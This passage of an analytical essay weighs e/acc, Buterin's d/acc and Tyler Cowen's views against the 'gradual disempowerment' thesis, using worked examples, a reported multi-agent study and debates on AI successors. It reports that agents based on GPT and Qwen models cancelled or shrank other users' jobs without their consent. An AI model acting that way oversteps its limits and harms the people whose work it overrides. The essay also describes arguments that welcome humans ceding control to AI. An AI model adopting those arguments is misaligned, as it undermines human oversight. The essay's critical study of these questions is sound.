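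They then extend the idea to groups. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms", made up of people as a body is made up of cells, that compete for resources. They argue that capitalism is also a form of intelligence because it directs resources to the meta-organisms most useful to civilisation. This part of the argument is an analogy, since England's hypothesis concerns physical systems and the two writers offer no measurements to show that it applies to corporations.

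Their case against central control goes further than Andreessen's use of Hayek. They argue that officials have incomplete information, which gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy. Even a government that watched everything would fail, because it would have to work with models simple enough for people to understand, and society is too chaotic for such models. They add that corruption at the top can ruin the whole system, and that officials tend to make society more uniform so that they can manage it, which leaves it less able to adapt.

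The point about simple models might not apply to advanced AI. If the limit is human understanding, a planner could get around it by letting AI do the planning. Verdon and Bayeslord could still argue from corruption and uniformity, since those arguments don't depend on how clever the planner is.

### What Fisher's theorem predicts

Beff Jezos and Bayeslord argue for the value of variety by citing a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. They say that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness here is the number of successors that a member of each type leaves, and variance measures how much the types differ in fitness.

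If two types of firm are equally common and have fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.2, their mean fitness is 1.1. Each type is 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1, or about 54.5%, of all firms, and the mean rises to about 1.109. The increase of about 0.009 equals the variance divided by the original mean, 0.01 / 1.1. If both types had a fitness of 1.1, the mean would not change.

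| Generation | Share of the fitter type | Mean fitness | Variance | Rise in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.100 | 0.0100 | 0.0091 |
| 10 | 86% | 1.172 | 0.0048 | 0.0041 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.195 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |

So variety does drive adaptation, as the two writers say, but selection also uses up that variety. By generation 20, nearly all the firms are alike and progress has almost stopped. A market needs a steady supply of new kinds of firm to keep improving, which is a reasonable argument against rules that make experiments difficult.

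If firms that remove people from their decisions are the fitter type, the theorem predicts that they will take over. It does not show whether anyone will be better off, because fitness measures only the number of successors. The calculation also holds each type's fitness fixed, whereas in the hundred-firm example every firm's result got worse as delegation spread.

### Masters or ancestors

Andreessen honours the founders of e/acc but expects a different future for humanity than they do. He promises that people will stay in charge and get richer. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Some members, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists and think that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. Jezos and Bayeslord compare attachment to the human form with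 the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe.

Nozick holds that people's consent makes an outcome just, whereas Verdon and Bayeslord value freedom because it produces variety, which helps civilisation grow. If people freely chose to stop at some comfortable level of technology, Nozick would not object, but the e/acc founders would call it a recipe for "catastrophic failure". Someone who pays for an AI assistant has not agreed to be replaced by its successors, and this version of e/acc doesn't seem to require such consent.

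The founders describe their aim as following the "will of the universe". The obvious objection is that what nature favours need not be good. A reader commenting on Beff Jezos's post illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. Even if the doctor's science is sound, it gives the woman no reason to die.

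A better version of e/acc would drop the idea that the universe has a will and argue from survival. Whatever people value, they can only protect it if their civilisation lasts, and civilisations that refuse to grow lose to those that grow. Verdon and Bayeslord also point out that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had been able to prevent its successors. They add that people needn't fear a future of clever but unconscious machines, because conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage.

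Nobody knows whether the claim about consciousness is true. The argument from earlier species appeals to the winners, since the species that died out gained nothing. The argument from survival is much stronger. Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors say something very similar, that competition removes those who hold back. The two sides largely agree about where unrestrained competition leads, but disagree about whether people should welcome it and whether they could stop it.

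### Who may set limits

The technology site Techdirt has criticised the movement for denying that democratic regulation is legitimate. Both texts provide some basis for this. Andreessen attacks experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable", which is a fair complaint about some agencies but doesn't apply to a law passed by an elected parliament. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord object mainly that governments are incompetent, and their warning against over-regulation leaves room for a little regulation. But they never say what a majority would be entitled to do if it wanted to slow down.

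Verdon has suggested an alternative to the ballot, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that billionaires are "kind of proof-of-stake voting" (Fortune, 2023). Some cryptocurrencies use proof of stake to confirm transactions, giving more weight to people who have put up more of the currency. In a market, too, people who own more have more influence over what gets built. That may reward good judgement, but if AI reduced what people could earn from work, most of them would have less and less influence.

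Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of the movement's enthusiasm. In *My techno-optimism*, published six weeks after the manifesto, Buterin (2023) agreed that technology has brought enormous benefits and that even a decade of delay would be very harmful. He objected that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that maximising profit will not automatically lead in the right direction.

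Buterin's evidence comes from environmental problems that people have solved. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it in the Montreal Protocol. Public concern led engineers to work on solar panels and companies and governments to fund the research, and after decades the panels became cheap. Buterin credits this kind of deliberate effort, not an "inexorable" techno-capital machine. Markets did much to lower the price of the panels, but public concern helped set that goal.

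Buterin therefore proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. People would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as protections against pandemics and cyberattacks. His January 2025 follow-up, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), added "democratic" to the description.

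This could help against terrorists and tyrants, but gradual disempowerment can happen without either. A vaccine or a secure messaging app gives an employer no new reason to hire people. Buterin seems to see the difficulty, since he writes that where there is any competition, civilisations in which humans "take a back seat" would outperform those that insist on human control. He also finds it very hard to imagine a friendly world run by superintelligent AI in which people are more than pets. Andreessen similarly compares people to zoo animals, but he blames the state, while Buterin blames competition.

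### The argument in 2026

Verdon and Buterin debated on a podcast from Andreessen's firm, which reposted the episode in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (Lazzarin, Buterin and Verdon, 2026). According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it. He was still arguing from physics in a later interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (Hsu), which has chapters titled "Accelerate or Die" and "EAC Physics Framework".

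Verdon's claim is a serious answer to the fear that one company or government will control AI, but a much weaker one to gradual disempowerment. In the hundred-firm example, power is very widely dispersed, and all the firms still delegate. Competition among many AI developers might even speed up disempowerment, because each employer would have more and cheaper ways to replace its staff.

Buterin has given more attention to the people who use AI. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (May 2026) discussed the risks of over-reliance and the idea of "sanctuary technology", which would provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom or agency. A person could choose such tools freely, but employers under pressure to cut costs may not choose them for their workers.

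The blogger Scott Alexander had defended a plan in which safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make a very powerful AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In late November, Buterin (2026) replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to win the race, because in both cases a group that considers itself good accelerates to get there first. He expressed sympathy for laboratories that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

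EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists Buterin's preferred safeguards as open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Users and developers could adopt the first three without waiting for a government. International oversight would require states to agree on limits and enforce them, the kind of top-down control that Verdon and Bayeslord consider unworkable.

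## Tyler Cowen on AI adoption and human control

Tyler Cowen defends AI without promising a utopia or appealing to physics. He expects AI to change almost everything, but slowly, because people and institutions will take a long time to learn to use it well. He also doubts that humanity will lose control of its future to AI, because he thinks nobody controlled it before AI.

### Why Cowen expects a slow take-off

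Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, began with the "cost disease" that the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. When some industries become more productive, the rest still have to match the wages their staff could earn elsewhere, so they take up a growing share of spending. If a country spends $50 on goods and $50 on teaching, and AI cuts the price of goods by 90%, people who buy the same amounts as before will spend $5 on goods and $50 on teaching. Teaching will have grown from half of the economy to 91% of it, and even free goods would then save people only another $5.

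Cowen says that much of government, and the sectors that depend on its funding, are slow to adopt AI. He told one AI enthusiast that attending a university's Faculty Senate meeting would be enough to show this.

Other inputs also become bottlenecks. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients will see few of them until regulators approve drugs faster. Cowen expects similar delays from energy shortages and from employees who hate AI. He also uses the O-ring model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the weakest contributor determines the quality of the whole. In teams of people and AI, people will soon be the weakest contributors, so a cleverer AI will add little.

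Suppose AI does a share *s* of all necessary work for free, only people can do the rest, and everyone moves to the work that is left. A product that took 100 hours of human work now takes 100 × (1 − *s*) hours, so the same people can make at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as much.

| Share of work AI does (*s*) | Human hours per product | Maximum output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 times |
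| 0.99 | 1 | 100 times |

Cowen's forecast is far below these ceilings. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which would make the economy about 10% larger after 20 years than it would be without AI. That would require AI to take over only about 9% of necessary work. So his caution must come mostly from the pace of adoption, which he judges from history. Growth in North America has rarely been far from 2% a year, and electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread, though he expects AI to spread faster.

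The ceiling protects human influence only while people are the bottleneck. A factory owner who is waiting for an inspector has to keep the inspector happy, but if the factory is waiting for electricity or chips, whoever owns those has the leverage. When AI does 99% of the work, the people who do the last 1% are extremely valuable until a machine can do that too. They might see no warning in their wages. Employers would have more and more reason to replace them and, where the bottleneck is a legal requirement, to lobby for its repeal.

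Slow adoption therefore delays gradual disempowerment more than it rules it out.

### Work, pressure and identity

Cowen stood by his estimate in May 2026. In a New York speech reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he forecast growth of 2.5% a year instead of 2%. He said that 40–50% of the US economy, including government, universities and healthcare, would be "very slow to adjust", and that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment.

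Cowen and Andreessen are equally confident about employment, but Cowen is more open about who will lose out. He expects lawyers, consultants and financiers who built careers on elite credentials to lose ground to people who take initiative, and thinks those who fall in status will suffer more than those who rise will gain.

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicted that gathering data for AI could become one of the largest sectors of the economy. He also expects many more people to run experiments or be the subjects of them. If AI developers need such data, the people who hold it will have some bargaining power. But Cowen can also imagine a system of compulsory licences, under which a company would have to hand over its data for a fixed fee. Companies would then have little bargaining power, because they couldn't refuse.

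Cowen acknowledges the pressure to adopt AI. He says nobody forces him to work harder, but AI has made him busier, and if he were 18 he would feel he had to work hard to keep up. Even a dog trainer who learns to use AI gets "a big leg up" on other dog trainers. Each trainer chooses freely, and dog owners may get better service. But once all the trainers use AI, none has an advantage over the others, and none can easily stop. Critics of voluntary reliance describe the same mechanism, with higher stakes.

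AI can displace people in private life too. In May 2025, Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on AI and human identity in The Free Press. *The mixed impact AI systems will have* (Rainie, 2025) quotes their questions, including "What is there left for our species to do?"

Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025) reprinted passages by Balwit and Cowen. Balwit used to take pride in writing 2,000 words an hour, a skill she now calls obsolete. She sometimes takes a hard question to Claude instead of to her partner, whose brilliance is a big part of why they are together. She finds this "eerie and uncomfortable", even though she chooses it freely and few users can be better informed about Claude. Her partner, who had no part in the choice, gets asked less often. Cowen wrote that, at 63 and with tenure, he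 was not worried for himself, but he wondered every day how to stay relevant.

### "Gradual Empowerment?" and an answer

Cowen replied to Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors in February 2025 in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on Marginal Revolution. He called their case "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but was "very far from convinced".

Cowen first asked when humans were ever in control. He then pointed out that people were already copying DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, very cheaply, and asked why the future shouldn't be decentralised, with many human owners keeping each other in check.

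Cowen argued that anyone who faced a united society alone would have almost no bargaining power, with or without AI. But societies rarely unite against people who aren't criminals, he said, because their members don't collude enough. He saw no reason to expect AI systems to collude enough either, especially across the divide between China and America. He concluded that "checks and balances forever" was much more likely than disempowerment.

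The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Cowen had answered an argument that nobody had made. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the scenario requires no collusion among AI systems, and cited a reader's observation that the word "collusion" doesn't appear in the paper. People would need to coordinate to stop one another from handing over more and more decisions to AI, and Mowshowitz doubts that they can.

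Mowshowitz also grants the decentralised future that Cowen describes, in which everyone has an obedient superintelligence. He expects owners to let their AI act on its own because this works better, and he expects those who insist on approving each step to lose to those who don't. People would still nominally own the systems but would no longer make the decisions. He argues that rivalry among AI systems wouldn't protect humans, just as checks and balances among humans don't protect monkeys.

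Mowshowitz agrees that no one was ever in control. But he argues that human preferences, unequally weighted, still shaped what happened, because those in power needed people's cooperation. When institutions failed people badly enough, people could change or replace them.

Cowen's remarks about collusion don't count against Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors, who can accept all of them. His point about cheap copying is a good reply to a different fear, that a few rich people will own all the AI. He is right that humanity has never controlled its course, but people can still lose the influence they have.

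The argument about the lone individual deserves more credit than Mowshowitz gives it. Lone workers avoid exploitation partly because other employers would offer them a better deal, and this protection fades if no employer needs them. But societies also look after pensioners and disabled people who will never work again. A critic can reply that these people have votes and working relatives, and that most workers expect to grow old. Those reasons would still apply to some extent in a world run largely by AI, but it is hard to say how much.

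Mowshowitz's answer is also weaker for institutions that face little competition. Competition may well force a trading firm to let its AI act alone, but a public university or a tax office can perform badly for years without a rival taking its place. Cowen estimates that slow sectors like these make up 40–50% of the economy. His essay on take-off therefore contains a better reply to the paper than his actual reply does, although it mostly gives reasons for expecting delay.

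### Cheap models and scarce computing power

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American businesses, from startups to Fortune 500 companies, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The two committees' chairmen regard this adoption as a danger, so they had no motive to play down the risks.

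According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither company has paid a Chinese developer.

This supports Cowen's prediction about cheap copying. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer does next. But the supply of new models depends on a few developers and, in China, on the state. The committees found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences required large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They also found that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. DoorDash estimated that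 replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

Running a model also takes computing power, which is much harder to copy. Anyone can download the same weights, but a company with a thousand times as many chips can run roughly a thousand times as many copies. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated, largely from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its computing power.

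Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. These figures suggest that free models alone won't produce the even spread of power that Cowen has in mind. They don't show that one owner dominates, because they compare countries, sites and chip suppliers, and several American companies compete fiercely.

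### When everyone has their own agent

Even if ownership were widely spread, people's agents would have to coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own AI agent with a single agent that served everyone. The study ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where users had to share a scarce resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their shared budget allowed. Separate agents based on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, even though they could message each other, while a single agent achieved 64%.

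Nobody had told the agents to harm one another. In bigger teams, many agents never acted. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, although those based on Opus 5 never did. In a test with shared food orders and travel bookings, one user made a special request. In cases that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request at least 94% of the time, but had the message in view only about half to two-thirds of the time.

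Fairly simple rules often helped. In a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients and rebooked the people they displaced. Clear instructions raised the agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. In the food and travel test, blocking an order until the agent had read its messages made most of the failed Opus 5 runs succeed. Paliskara and colleagues warn, however, that nobody may be able to impose such rules on systems that emerge on their own.

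These tasks were short and measured how well a group did rather than whether its members kept any influence. Still, they show that agents can leave their users collectively worse off without colluding. They also complicate Cowen's case for checks and balances, because the obvious remedy for conflict between agents is to put one agent in charge of everything.

AI systems can also act alike without agreeing to. In an experiment reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents and people chose routes after receiving a forecast about other drivers. Agents built on the same model tended to react the same way, which left the group worse off. Two other model families showed the same tendency less consistently. A world with millions of owners but only a few underlying models may be less decentralised than it looks, and checking for collusion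 wouldn't reveal this.

### Larger organisations run by fewer people

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Nobel laureate economist Roger Myerson gives a reason to expect AI to concentrate power even without a monopoly. He divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs over the internet during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Networkers take in digital information, apply what they know and produce more digital information, which is what developers train AI to do.

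Motors replaced muscle power, and electric communication made human thinking more useful over long distances. Large organisations therefore needed many more educated people, and Myerson suggests that this growing middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse the trend. If administration needs few paid staff, a small group can direct a much larger company or government department. Myerson calls all such predictions "informed speculation". He proposes taxing AI to subsidise human education and strengthening the local foundations of political institutions.

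Cowen and Myerson expect largely the same people to lose out. Cowen told the DeepMind audience that perhaps two-thirds of London's well-paid rule-followers would be "toast" within 20 to 25 years, and noted that such people more or less run many countries. Myerson worries that nobody will take their place, while Cowen expects "AI maniacs", including teenagers with terrible grades, to do so.

Cowen also described a think tank looking for one person who could use AI agents to do the work of a whole think tank. If that becomes common, AI could help small organisations compete with large ones, contrary to Myerson's prediction. It could also let large ones do without most of their staff. Both are consistent with what AI can do now, and much may depend on who can afford the computing power.

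### Whether losing power would be bad

Hanania (2026) also takes this view in *Humans Were Never in Control*, a reply to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had worried that even a hundredfold rise in GDP might leave most people with little to look forward to. Its subtitle is "Stop demanding the impossible". That would be a fair answer to a demand that humanity choose its future at will, but Piper had asked for something more modest, a world that people are eager to live in. People have sometimes won better worlds through strikes, votes and revolts without anyone being in overall control.

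Matthew Barnett went further in a January 2025 comment on the paper's Effective Altruism Forum post. He argued that peaceful disempowerment could be good, as the decline of the aristocracy was. Aristocrats lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but many did not become worse off, and most other people gained. Likewise, people and AI systems with different goals could both benefit from trade. He added that AI systems might themselves deserve moral consideration, in which case their gains would count too. Barnett's case rests on everyone's welfare, whereas the founders of e/acc accept non-human successors for the sake of growth.

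The obvious objection is that aristocrats lost power to other humans. The new industrialists and voters also needed food, safety and clean water, so a society run for their benefit still met the aristocrats' basic needs. AI systems need electricity and chips, so a society run for them might not meet human needs. And if AI systems turn out to have no experiences, nobody's gain would make up for what people lost. David Duvenaud drew a warning from the same history in his interview with Wiblin. He said the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet still missed out on most of the new wealth.

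Another forum user, Ian Turner, asked Barnett what people would have to trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people could live off their property, as retirees do, under laws that protected it. Turner then asked whether AI systems would earn higher returns and end up owning everything.

Both could be right. Suppose people own 90% of all capital and earn 3% a year on it, while AI systems own 10% and earn 6%, and both reinvest all their earnings. After about 153 years, people own only 10%, but their capital is more than 90 times what it was. Barnett said in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that a tiny human share of world income would be acceptable if people still lived very well. But those laws have to hold for the whole 153 years, while the people they protect become less and less able to defend them.

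### Cowen on slowing AI and on legitimacy

Cowen has not come to advocate slowing AI. At DeepMind he predicted political movements to slow or stop the changes, but doubted that they could succeed for long, because companies could have AI work done in other countries. He said he could not see how anyone would shut out a more productive technology in the long run. In September the Substack account City Zero summarised him as warning that slowing down could hand the lead to China, though this is only second-hand evidence of his view.

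The evidence for the warning is mixed. Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028, which suggests that America could pause briefly without falling behind. But the House committees cited an American developer's finding that a new Chinese open-weight model was about as good at building cyberattacks as a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

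Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could bet on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that they already do, and that their advice has mostly been to buy shares in companies such as Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, which is what matters to investors, but disagree with the optimists about what happens afterwards. Share prices are an even worse test of gradual disempowerment, because companies that replaced their workers and gained influence over governments might be very profitable.

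Cowen's tone on human control has changed more than his conclusion. He still thinks powerful AI will probably be good overall, but he told the DeepMind audience to be "broadly agnostic" about changes this large and added that anyone who is agnostic ought to be worried. He once spoke only of human owners who check one another. He now also expects governments and AI to compete, depend on each other and clash without ever settling the matter, in an arrangement that is "not narrowly democratic in the traditional sense".

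Cowen expects people to spend much of their political lives debating where legitimate authority lies. He thinks AI will be better at that debate, but that people will insist on having it themselves. This is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody can keep a more productive technology out of the market. Voters might resist AI in politics more than customers resist it in call centres, but a party that let AI write its arguments would have an advantage over one that refused.
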